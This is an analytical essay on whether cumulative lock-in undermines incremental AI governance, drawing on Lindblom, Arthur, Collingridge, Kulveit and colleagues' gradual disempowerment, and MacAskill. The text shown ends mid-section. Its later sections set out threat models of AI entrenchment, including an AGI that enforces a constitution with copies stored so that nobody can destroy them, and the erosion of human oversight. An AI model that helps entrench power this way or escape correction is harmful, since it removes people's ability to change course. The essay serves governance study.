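# Does cumulative lock-in refute incremental AI governance, or only call for reversibility safeguards?

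## Incremental governance, path dependence and lock-in

Incremental governance means making small changes to existing arrangements, watching the results and correcting course, without a full plan. Political scientists call it incrementalism or, after a famous article, muddling through. Governments and organisations largely handle artificial intelligence this way. For example, a ministry runs a pilot, a regulator issues guidance and amends it after complaints, and a hospital uses AI to draft letters before using it to sort referrals. Those who take such steps usually expect to be able to reverse them.

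Critics of incremental AI governance argue that small steps can add up to a situation that is practically impossible to reverse, even if each step was easy to undo at the time. Incremental governance would then undermine the ability to correct mistakes, which it depends on. Defenders answer that people can deliberately preserve reversibility through laws that expire, staged releases and duties to keep a working alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an official report on how the state might regulate the most capable AI models, also warns that early design and governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies".

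### Lindblom's method

The classic account of incrementalism is the political scientist Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom imagined an official making policy on inflation. The official could rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, list every possible policy, including the abolition of markets, and use economic theory to work out which one achieves the most. Lindblom called this the root method and thought it beyond human capacity for complex problems. Alternatively, the official could aim for level prices, with perhaps one or two other goals, and set most other values aside for the moment. This is the start of what he called the branch method, or successive limited comparisons.

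An official using the branch method compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one and from each other, which reduces how much the official needs to know. In Lindblom's example, an official choosing between two juvenile court procedures doesn't need a general theory of why young people commit crimes, only knowledge of what happened when earlier procedures differed in similar ways. The official then makes a small change, looks at the result and makes another.

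Values that the official has ignored still have defenders. Other agencies and interest groups act as "watchdogs", Lindblom argued, and either head off damage in advance or repair it afterwards. His example was the distribution of income in the United States. No part of the government surveyed it as a whole, yet farm groups, unions, tax authorities and housing and health agencies produced a policy between them, each adjusting to what the others did. (The example cuts both ways. If many bodies can arrive at a sensible outcome that none of them planned, they can arrive at a bad one by the same route.)

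Lindblom gave four reasons why an official who proceeds like this avoids serious lasting mistakes. First, the official has learned from past steps what similar steps are likely to do. Second, no single step has to settle the problem, so none requires a prediction beyond anyone's knowledge. Third, the official can test earlier predictions while taking each new step. Fourth, the official "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly", more quickly than if the steps were large and far apart.

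The case for incrementalism depends mostly on that last reason, the quick remedy of errors. The other three make errors smaller and easier to spot, but an official who spots an error may still be unable to undo it. Lindblom observed only that errors can often be remedied quickly, and nothing in his method guarantees it. He admitted that one agency might destroy a value before another could step in, and replied that every form of organisation runs this risk. That is a fair answer to advocates of comprehensive planning, but it doesn't establish how often the repair comes in time.

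Lindblom also conceded that the method has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values, and that it can lead officials to miss excellent policies only because the chain of past steps does not suggest them. He remarked that an American and a Swiss discussing antitrust law may baffle each other because each thinks from a different national chain of decisions. So he saw that earlier steps shape which later steps come to mind. The literature on path dependence is largely about a separate question, whether earlier steps also make it harder to reverse course.

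### Path dependence, lock-in and irreversibility

Path dependence means that earlier choices change the cost or likelihood of later ones. Writers use the term both loosely and strictly, often without saying which sense they mean. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) compares two definitions. William Sewell's requires only that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. Under this definition, a path may be easy to leave, and the past may matter because it provokes a reaction against it. Margaret Levi's stricter definition requires that once a country has started down a track, the costs of reversal are very high. Pierson sided with Levi and tied path dependence to increasing returns, where each step along a path makes another step along it more likely because the current course becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives.

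He illustrated the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a value that nobody could have predicted at the start and that depends mostly on the early draws.

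Scott Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, thinks people read too much into this picture. The order of the draws makes no difference in the urn, since red then black leaves the same four balls as black then red. He also thinks path dependence does not require increasing returns, because any limit on money, space or time can produce it when one choice rules out another. His distinction between outcomes and long-run equilibria matters more for AI. History can affect what happens in every period without changing the long run. For instance, rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, but the share of wet days over a century hardly depends on the weather on the first day. Similarly, evidence that one AI rule influenced the next does not by itself show that it fixed where regulation ends up.

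Page's retelling of Jacob Hacker's work on American health insurance illustrates the stricter sense. During the Second World War, wage controls kept firms from raising pay but let them raise benefits, and some began to offer health insurance. Workers and unions came to expect it, and companies emerged that served employers rather than individuals. No one had to decide that Americans should get health insurance through their jobs, but each development made other arrangements harder to reach.

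Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, in which leaving the path has become so difficult or unlikely that few outcomes remain possible. It is hard to define precisely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers defining it as a state that society cannot escape, but finds that this leaves out a central case, in which rulers keep a society the way they like it although they could change it. Defining lock-in as a state that very probably persists leaves out a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, which keeps changing but stays within a narrow range.

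MacAskill prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave in "AGI and Lock-in", an essay on the possible consequences of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). They define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. Suppose that ten ways of deciding benefit claims each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing in the long run, and that after some event two of them share 95 per cent of the probability. The event has largely locked in the method of deciding claims, even if the law still permits all ten.

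As MacAskill says, this definition sets no sharp boundary, because it gives no thresholds for "notable" and "significantly". Lock-in is a matter of degree and applies to individual features, so an agency may have locked in its use of AI while remaining free to change suppliers. The definition also covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a sound rule that is hard to repeal may be locked in too.

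Cumulative lock-in results from many steps together, even though each could have been undone on its own at the time. MacAskill calls an extreme version "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more.

Strict irreversibility differs from lock-in because no amount of money or effort can restore the earlier state. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs one way, so the word needs a narrower meaning to be useful. It may refer to the value of staying flexible while the future is uncertain, or to the loss of something unique in kind. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he described some losses as irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, or because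 what can be done is not enough. A death is irreversible immediately, without a series of steps leading up to it. Under lock-in, money and effort could often still restore the old arrangement, but doing so would now take so much money, political effort and lost service that hardly anyone will attempt it.

### A worked example: ten offices

Suppose a public agency has ten offices that decide benefit claims, and automates them one at a time. Each automated office turns out to do 6 units of harm, net of savings, over the agency's planning period. Bringing back human staff would prevent that harm.

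If only one office has automated, undoing that step costs 1 unit, because the other nine can lend experienced people. As more offices automate, there are fewer people to lend and more offices that need them, so let each pair of automated offices add 2 units to the total cost. With *k* automated offices there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so undoing all of them costs *k* for the offices plus *k*(*k* − 1) for the pairs, or *k*². Undoing only the latest costs *k*² − (*k* − 1)², or 2*k* − 1.

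| Automated offices | Cost of undoing the latest | Harm that this prevents | Cost of undoing all | Harm that this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 | 13 | 6 | 49 | 42 |
| 10 | 19 | 6 | 100 | 60 |

Up to the third office, everything works as Lindblom would expect. The agency notices the harm, takes one step back and is better off. At the fourth office, one step back costs 7 and prevents only 6 in harm, so an official who considers only that step will leave the arrangement as it is.

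That official is making a mistake. Undoing all four offices costs 16 and prevents 24 units of harm. The later steps cost only 5, 3 and 1, but the first costs 7 and prevents 6, so an official who looks one step ahead never takes it. At the fifth office full reversal is still worthwhile, costing 25 and preventing 30. To find this out, the agency has to compare the present with a distant alternative, which the branch method spares it from doing. It then has to carry out a large change of the kind that Lindblom thought democracies almost never make. At the sixth office full reversal breaks even. From the seventh on, no retreat of any length is worth its cost, and an agency with all ten offices automated will tolerate 60 units of harm because ending it would cost 100. Nothing strictly irreversible has happened, since the agency could still restore the old service, but it has good reason not to.

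The agency would have stopped earlier if it had seen the harm by the third office. The trap needs harm that appears late, or officials who judge each office separately. A manager who asks what it would take to restore one office, with the other nine still fully staffed, gets the answer 1 every time. That answer is correct for each office on its own but far too low for the tenth, which adds 19.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. With 12 units of harm per office, reversing one step stops being worthwhile only at the seventh office. The burden of full reversal would equal its benefit at the twelfth, but an agency with ten offices never gets that far. If the offices did not depend on each other for staff, the burden of reversing a step would not rise.

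A reversibility safeguard works on that dependence. Say the agency keeps a shared pool of trained claims staff, large enough to hold the reversal cost at 1 per office however many have automated. Undoing four offices then costs 4 and prevents 24; undoing ten costs 10 and prevents 60. Reversal pays at every point, one office at a time or all at once. (The pool costs something to keep, which these sums leave out.)

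### The self-defeat argument and the safeguards reply

The self-defeat argument is that cumulative lock-in destroys the ability to correct mistakes, which incrementalism relies on. Its defenders include people who fear gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI. Defenders have to show that reversal costs in AI rise as they do in the ten offices, and that these costs exceed the harm before anyone has noticed the harm and acted. Given Page's distinction, they also need evidence about the long-run outcome, because showing that early choices influenced later ones would not be enough.

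The safeguards reply is that incrementalism survives if people deliberately protect reversibility. This is a natural extension of Lindblom's thinking. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a page of course notes on his article, already includes advice to enlarge future options and build review points into a programme. David Collingridge, a theorist of how societies control technology, made a fuller case. Defenders of this reply have to show that a real safeguard can keep the reversal cost down as the number of steps grows, and that it will still work when the harm is discovered. They also have to show that somebody will use it, because a reversal that costs 10 and prevents 60 of harm does no good until an official orders it.

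## The case that lock-in makes incremental governance self-defeating

The self-defeat argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governing by small steps works only if officials can reverse the steps that turn out badly.
2. The steps interact, so each one raises the cost of reversing the others.
3. Officials who judge each step on its own do not see this joint cost.
4. Past some point, reversal costs more than it gains, or the people who want it have lost the power to order it. Mistakes then stay uncorrected.
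5. Officials who follow the method faithfully therefore destroy the condition that makes it work.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Lindblom relied on errors being remedied quickly, and Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, lists five assumptions behind Lindblom's theory, including the belief that officials can remedy and reverse their decisions. Pal notes that theories of path dependence have challenged this assumption, while Lindblom's view of the limits of human reasoning has held up well. A strict reading of the premise would be too demanding, because a government can survive a few small errors that it cannot undo, but it is in trouble if such errors keep adding up.

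The next three premises are factual claims, and any of them may be false in a given case. Steps can make each other easier to reverse, since an agency that has withdrawn one AI system knows better how to withdraw the next. An official comparing two small changes can also ask how each would affect how hard it is to undo all the earlier ones. If that official still counts as an incrementalist, the argument refutes only careless incrementalism. Otherwise it refutes the method as Lindblom described it, because he recommended leaving such comparisons out.

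The fourth premise covers two situations. In the first, reversal is possible but expensive: the agency with ten offices kept its authority throughout, and could have restored its human staff if it had been willing to pay. In the second, which arises in some of the AI scenarios below, the people who would want to change course no longer have the votes, money or bargaining power to insist on it. A pool of trained claims staff lowers the cost of reversal, but it is little use to people who lack the power to have those staff brought back.

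### Small decisions, thresholds and delays

In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn described the problem in the third premise and called it the "tyranny of small decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only transport that ran reliably in all seasons and weather. People went by car, bus or plane whenever they could, so the railway could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959. The closure dismayed commuters, even though their own choices had deprived the railway of the fares it needed.

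Kahn's general point was that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, the market may respond with *X*, a hundred times as large, even if the same hundred people would have voted against *X*. Travellers to Ithaca chose how to make each journey, but none of them got to decide whether there should be a train. Kahn thought consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

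The travellers valued having a train available on bad days, but the tickets they bought on those days did not pay for it. Staff who can still decide benefit claims by hand are similarly most valuable when the automated system fails, but a manager who counts the cases they handle in an ordinary month will see little reason to keep them.

Kahn showed only that people can end up with a total they would not have chosen. The commuters' dismay doesn't prove that they would have paid what the line cost, and the railway, which could see the whole picture, made the final decision. Also, no step in the story makes other steps harder to reverse. The story supports the third premise but has no bearing on the second.

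Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner criticised incrementalism more directly in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979). They pointed to thresholds and delayed effects, which can make the results officials see after each step misleading.

In the ten-office example, suppose that the harm from automating an office appears only after two years. An agency that automates an office every eight months has automated four by the time it sees any harm, and undoing all four costs 16 and prevents harm worth 24. An equally watchful agency that automates one every four months has automated seven by then, and undoing all seven costs 49 but prevents harm worth only 42.

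Going more slowly would solve the problem of delay but not the problem of thresholds. Suppose claimants are harmed only once six offices have automated, because nobody is then left to hear complaints. The agency could wait ten years between steps and still learn nothing about this harm from the first five offices. It would need a theory that predicted the threshold, and the branch method was supposed to make such theories unnecessary.

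### Arthur's model of adoption

Steps can also reinforce each other without any plan. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this happens when a technology improves as more people adopt it. In his model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each user's old equipment has just worn out, so no one can wait, and each user keeps the new choice for good.

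Suppose half the users get 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the other half get 8 from A and 10 from B. Everyone also gets an extra 0.5 for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. At first, users follow their own taste. If B gets four adopters ahead, its lead is worth an extra 2, and users who naturally prefer A are indifferent. Once B leads by more than four, they choose B too, so every new user widens the lead and nobody chooses A again. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model, gives this threshold as the gap in natural preference divided by the gain per adopter, here 2 divided by 0.5.

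Until lock-in, each new user is equally likely to move the lead by one toward either technology. If indifferent users follow their own taste, lock-in comes when either technology is five ahead, which takes 25 arrivals on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning. A lead of three raises the leader's chance to 80 per cent, although the lead reflects only the order in which users happened to arrive.

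In the model, small corrections also stop working as the leader pulls further ahead. When A is five ahead, a user who prefers B loses only 0.5 by choosing it, so a subsidy of 1 for adopting B would win that user back. When A is 25 ahead, the loss is 10.5 and the same subsidy changes nobody's choice. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, wrote that a government that wants to keep both technologies in use is on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy will not revive the one that has fallen behind and a large subsidy may drive out the leader. Incremental governance relies mainly on small adjustments, which work only early on in this model.

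However, nobody in Arthur's model reverses a choice. "Switching" means that newcomers choose against their own taste, while existing users keep what they have. The model therefore shows why later choices may all go the same way, but not how hard it would be to undo the earlier ones. Railway gauge is a closer parallel to the ten offices. According to EH.net's entry on *path dependence*, a railway that has built its line is reluctant to change gauge unless its neighbours do too, so it has to coordinate with them as well as pay to convert its track.

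Lock-in also requires the gains from adoption to keep growing. Arthur noted in 1983 that two technologies can share a market if those gains level off. In the example, suppose the bonus from earlier adopters can never exceed 1.5. A user who prefers A then gets at least 10 from A and at most 9.5 from B, so they never switch. AI may resemble either case. Agencies that exchange records through one system gain whenever another agency joins, but an agency that uses AI to summarise its letters may gain nothing when others do the same.

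### How often is lock-in costly and avoidable?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubted that markets often get stuck with bad technologies, distinguished three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people come to regret a choice that is costly to change, but they could not have known better at the time. In the third, a better outcome was feasible and somebody knew this or could have found out, but people still did not get it. They accepted that the first two are common, but argued that only the third shows that a market has failed, and they found no good evidence of it.

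Their encyclopedia entry, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, examined another of Arthur's examples, in which B starts out worse than A but improves faster:

| Number of adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first user chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is only 4, and each later user finds A further ahead. After a hundred adoptions, everyone gets 20 from A but could have had 34 from B. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that somebody may own B, for example through a patent. If payoffs depend on the final number of adopters, a hundred users would get 3,400 from B and only 2,000 from A, so B's owner can afford to pay early adopters more than A's owner can. Even if nobody owns B, users who expect a hundred people to join will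 choose it from the start. Lasting and avoidable lock-in therefore requires both users who consider only the next payoff and somebody who knows better but fails to profit from it.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the standard examples. Writers on path dependence often say that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although August Dvorak's layout is faster. Most of the evidence for this came from Dvorak, who also supervised the US Navy study that others cited, and several further studies found little or no advantage. In home video, Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, about two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States. VHS overtook it within months because it could record for four hours when Betamax managed two. Buyers left the established path as soon as they had a good reason to. (The restatement of Arthur's model mentioned above still gives both cases as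 examples of lock-in to an inferior technology.)

The self-defeat argument holds up better against this criticism than Arthur's examples do. Incrementalism is meant to fix errors that nobody could have predicted, and second-degree path dependence consists of such errors when they are no longer worth undoing. Suppose that nobody could have known about the harm when the agency automated its seventh office. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, nothing inefficient has happened, because no retreat would be worthwhile, but the agency has still lost the ability to correct its mistake.

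Liebowitz and Margolis also limited their conclusion to markets. Under a state, often nobody owns the better arrangement, and the people who would benefit from it cannot sign an enforceable contract to compensate the rulers who would lose. Bad arrangements might therefore last a long time. Liebowitz and Margolis were less confident about law too, where new rules grow out of old ones, although they cited some evidence that law can avoid lock-in. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied how American states wrote their laws on limited liability companies and found that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

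For AI, this suggests that lock-in to a particular supplier is less worrying than lock-in to AI itself. A rival supplier has a strong incentive to help an agency change systems and may pay for the move. Few companies would gain from helping an agency stop using AI, so when the better option is to bring back human staff, there is usually no equivalent of B's owner to help with the switch.

### Gradual disempowerment

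The fullest version of the argument for AI comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state produce more or less what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
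3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

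People have a less familiar, implicit influence over their government. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever its constitution says. Soldiers and clerks can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues remark that people find it hard to notice how much this influence matters because they have never lived without it.

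The best evidence for this case comes from states that get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. These states depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their citizens tend to have less say in government. This is only a tendency, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. Oil states also still need human police and officials, so they aren't examples of states that can do without people altogether.

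The loss of influence would weaken Lindblom's watchdogs. A union can defend a neglected value because its members can stop work. If AI can do that work, the union may notice a mistake as quickly as before but have no way to make anyone fix it.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition drives the handover. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI act faster. Employers can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also cover minimum wages, payroll contributions and safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Public agencies face less of this pressure because people can't take a benefit claim to a competing agency, but they have budgets to meet, and governments fear falling behind other countries.

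Kulveit and colleagues add a mechanism they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a task, fewer of them learn to do it and employers spend less on training, even before AI can do the task well. The shortage of skilled people then becomes a further reason to use AI. In the ten offices, reversal would start getting harder before the first office has automated. This mechanism supports the second premise well, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much harder it makes reversal in any actual line of work.

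An obvious objection is that the economy, culture and the state hold each other in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same links can spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. (Many governments did eventually restrict and tax smoking, so the industry delayed the correction without preventing it.)

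They also describe corrections that move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI displaces many workers, and the state supports them with taxes on AI profits. Incomes recover, and an official who looks only at incomes will call the policy a success. But citizens now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their work or taxes. This is a difficult form of the third premise, because the successful correction itself makes later correction harder.

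The warning signs may also be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. The figures governments watch most closely, growth and living standards, would look excellent throughout.

Kulveit and colleagues argue for the second and third premises in some detail but give less support to the fourth. They assume that AI will come to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, and that people will not use their remaining votes and wealth to secure their position in time. They say the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", but do not identify the point at which it would. In Page's terms, they describe forces that act on each step and infer the long-run outcome from them.

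### Accumulating harms and unchecked work

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken economic and political institutions until a shock triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover.

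Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 10, and large-scale manipulation, weaker computer security, intrusive surveillance and economic disruption each lower this limit by 2. A shock of 5 does no lasting damage after two of these harms, when the limit is 6, but causes collapse after three, when it is 4. A regulator responsible for one of these harms would see a modest problem throughout.

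This is the kind of threshold that concerned Goodin and Waldner. It also makes the argument depend on whether societies recover between harms. If people learn to spot manipulation and engineers repair the security flaws, the limit rises again and the harms never accumulate. Kasirzadeh makes a good case that separate harms can interact, but assumes that they will accumulate faster than societies recover.

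Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to everyday users, who have to decide whether to check what an AI system has produced. Imagine ten colleagues who share a set of records. Checking an AI-written entry costs the checker 3 in time and is worth 1 to each of the ten, because everyone relies on the records. Whoever checks pays 3 and gets back 1, so nobody checks and everyone ends up with 0. If all ten checked, each would end up with 7. (The figures are invented, but the structure is the prisoner's dilemma that Hila uses.)

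Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in and presents it as an extension of Arthur's work. The condition is milder than the name suggests, because Hila treats such stable patterns as temporary, liable to shift when circumstances change, and thinks better communication and institutional norms can prevent the bad ones. For example, an employer that required everyone to check a share of the entries would change the outcome. In the model, sensible individual choices add up to a bad outcome, which supports the third premise, but this gives little reason to believe correction will ever become impossible.

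### Entrenchment by AI

MacAskill makes the strongest claims about permanence. His 2025 essay for Forethought begins with the objection that nothing in politics has lasted so far, because rulers die, their successors want different things, inventions upset the balance of power, and rivals invade or compete. He replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but his argument that politics is about to settle relies on what advanced AI could do.

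MacAskill's main example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. A dominant power first gives an AGI the goal of upholding the constitution. It then puts the AGI in charge of enforcement, or builds its military and police systems to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all. Finally, it reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, rather than having the Supreme Court interpret the American constitution. A single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could bind themselves by a treaty that AI systems enforce.

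Such a system would fully meet the fourth premise, because no later government could change course even if it wanted to. MacAskill uses "escape velocity" to describe how each period of secure rule helps a government secure a longer one. The government only has to stay in power until the technology for permanent rule arrives, so he thinks the point of no return could come well before that technology does.

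The scenario fits the other premises less well. MacAskill's rulers entrench themselves deliberately. His example becomes a case of incremental governance only if somebody else, such as a parliament, grants them one limited extension after another and judges each on its own. He does not argue that entrenchment would happen this way.

He explicitly assumes it is at least reasonably likely that AGI will arrive within our lifetimes and set off explosive technological growth. He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. The constitution also depends on people being able to give an AGI a goal that it keeps indefinitely. Even so, he estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by only about a third this century, leaving most of it unresolved.

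In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill writes that "we can't just muddle through" the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He criticises what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. He sees much to like in this method, but he expects many huge problems to arrive at once and thinks it gives no way to rank them. A government could not use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and it may favour quick wins over long-term interests.

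This objection is separate from the self-defeat argument. It would apply even if governments could reverse every step without difficulty, because they would still lack a direction. Lindblom's admission that his method can miss excellent policies points to a similar weakness.

### What the critics themselves propose

MacAskill's alternative to muddling through is to aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a very good future without having decided in advance what that future is. His provisional list of what viatopia needs includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, which is close to the reply that lock-in only calls for reversibility safeguards. But the list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He would therefore make some rules hard to reverse so that other choices stay open.

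Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of measure: tracking how much influence people still have, preventing AI from accumulating too much, strengthening human control, and working out how to align whole systems with human interests. Some of the tracking would be fairly simple. Governments could measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. These figures would weaken the third premise, because officials could then see the cumulative change as well as their own step.

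Still, Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their example of state support for displaced workers shows one reason a plan is hard to design. A government strong enough to limit AI's influence over the economy would itself have more power, and citizens who have lost their bargaining power at work would need some other way to hold that government to account.

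## The case that incremental governance only needs reversibility safeguards

Defenders of reversibility safeguards accept much of the argument that incremental governance defeats itself. But if officials get trapped because they ignore how hard it will be to reverse course, the obvious remedy is to take that difficulty into account and choose steps that keep reversal easy.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer

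Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, started from what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, control has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those harms are now well known, but change is very hard.

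Collingridge attributed the difficulty to entrenchment. For example, other technologies adjust to the car until changing the car means changing many of them too. The ten offices have the same problem.

Most attempts to resolve the dilemma try to improve prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people will always make mistakes and that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance. He instead proposed keeping mistakes easy to fix, through three rules that he considered equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open.

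Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was therefore more incrementalism. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace much of his thinking to Lindblom and also report a stricter rule, that societies ought to avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. They complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging with Collingridge's proposed response.

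### Control cost and insensitivity to error

Collingridge defined a decision as easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can end just as quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of applying the remedy the control cost. Reversal cost is the control cost when the remedy is to undo the step. If nobody knows the control cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money.

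He also recommended technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice soon comes to light and leaves people not much worse off than the right one. Suppose an agency can automate its benefit claims in two ways. An integrated system saves 10 units a year but takes three years and 20 units to remove. A modular system saves only 8 a year, but the agency can remove it in six months for 2 units. If either system proves faulty, it does 12 units of net harm a year until it is gone. Over five years, if the agency notices any fault at once, the results are:

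| | Integrated system | Modular system |
|---|---|---|
| Savings if it works | 50 | 40 |
| Harm before removal if it is faulty | 36 | 6 |
| Cost of removal if it is faulty | 20 | 2 |
| Total loss if it is faulty | 56 | 8 |

The modular system is much less sensitive to error, but it saves the agency 10 units less if nothing goes wrong. The integrated system does better on average only if the chance of a fault is below about 17 per cent.

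Croy thinks Collingridge's case fails here. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy argues that if people really knew nothing about the future, they would have no reason to prefer the correctable option to any other. An agency that cannot predict harm cannot tell whether the chance of a fault is above or below 17 per cent, or whether a fault would cost 12 units a year or 1. Similarly, nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars.

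Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it, and he was partly right. The agency can learn from its contracts and staff lists that removing the system would take three years, even if it has no idea what might go wrong. But to decide how much to pay to shorten that time, it needs at least a rough guess about the harm.

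Croy's own advice is more modest and easier to defend. Developers should always keep some correctable options among those they are working on, but not every technology has to be correctable. For education, he preferred software that informs a teacher's decisions to software that makes them, because teachers can adapt to unexpected cases. He allowed that this advantage would shrink if computers came to match human judgement. Another advantage of software that informs decisions, however good computers become, is that the people still making them keep the skills the agency would need to go back.

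### The hedging circle

In Collingridge's hedging circle, cautious planning can create the dependence it was meant to serve. Energy planners do not know how much electricity people will want, and they fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume high growth and build large power stations in advance. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then appears right, and the planners plan the same way again.

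Each time, expanding the existing system looks like the safe choice because planners define error as failing to meet the high forecast. Smaller local plants and energy efficiency look riskier, although they would leave more room to change course. An agency could repeat this pattern by buying enough AI capacity for a large rise in claims, then finding uses for the excess. Those uses would count as demand in the next budget round.

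### Four signs of inflexibility

Collingridge listed four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: a long lead time, a large unit size, high capital requirements, and dependence on special infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied them to prefabricated high-rise flats, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries, and the American space shuttle. Such projects may produce each unit of output cheaply once they are running, but they are slow and expensive to change if they turn out to be mistakes.

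Applied to AI, the signs separate three purchases fairly clearly:

| | Lead time | Unit size | Capital | Special infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Minutes | One user | Almost none | None |
| AI benefits system | Months or years | A whole agency | Moderate | Linked records and a supplier's cloud services |
| AI data centre | Years | Very large | Very high | Power, cooling and specialised chips |

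A government benefits system is harder to leave than a chatbot subscription, which a user can cancel at the end of the month. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what moving an essential service to another cloud provider may require: rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing the identity and monitoring services, rebuilding whatever the old provider's models had been tuned to do, and retraining staff. A government may therefore have full legal authority over a service but be unable to move it without disrupting it.

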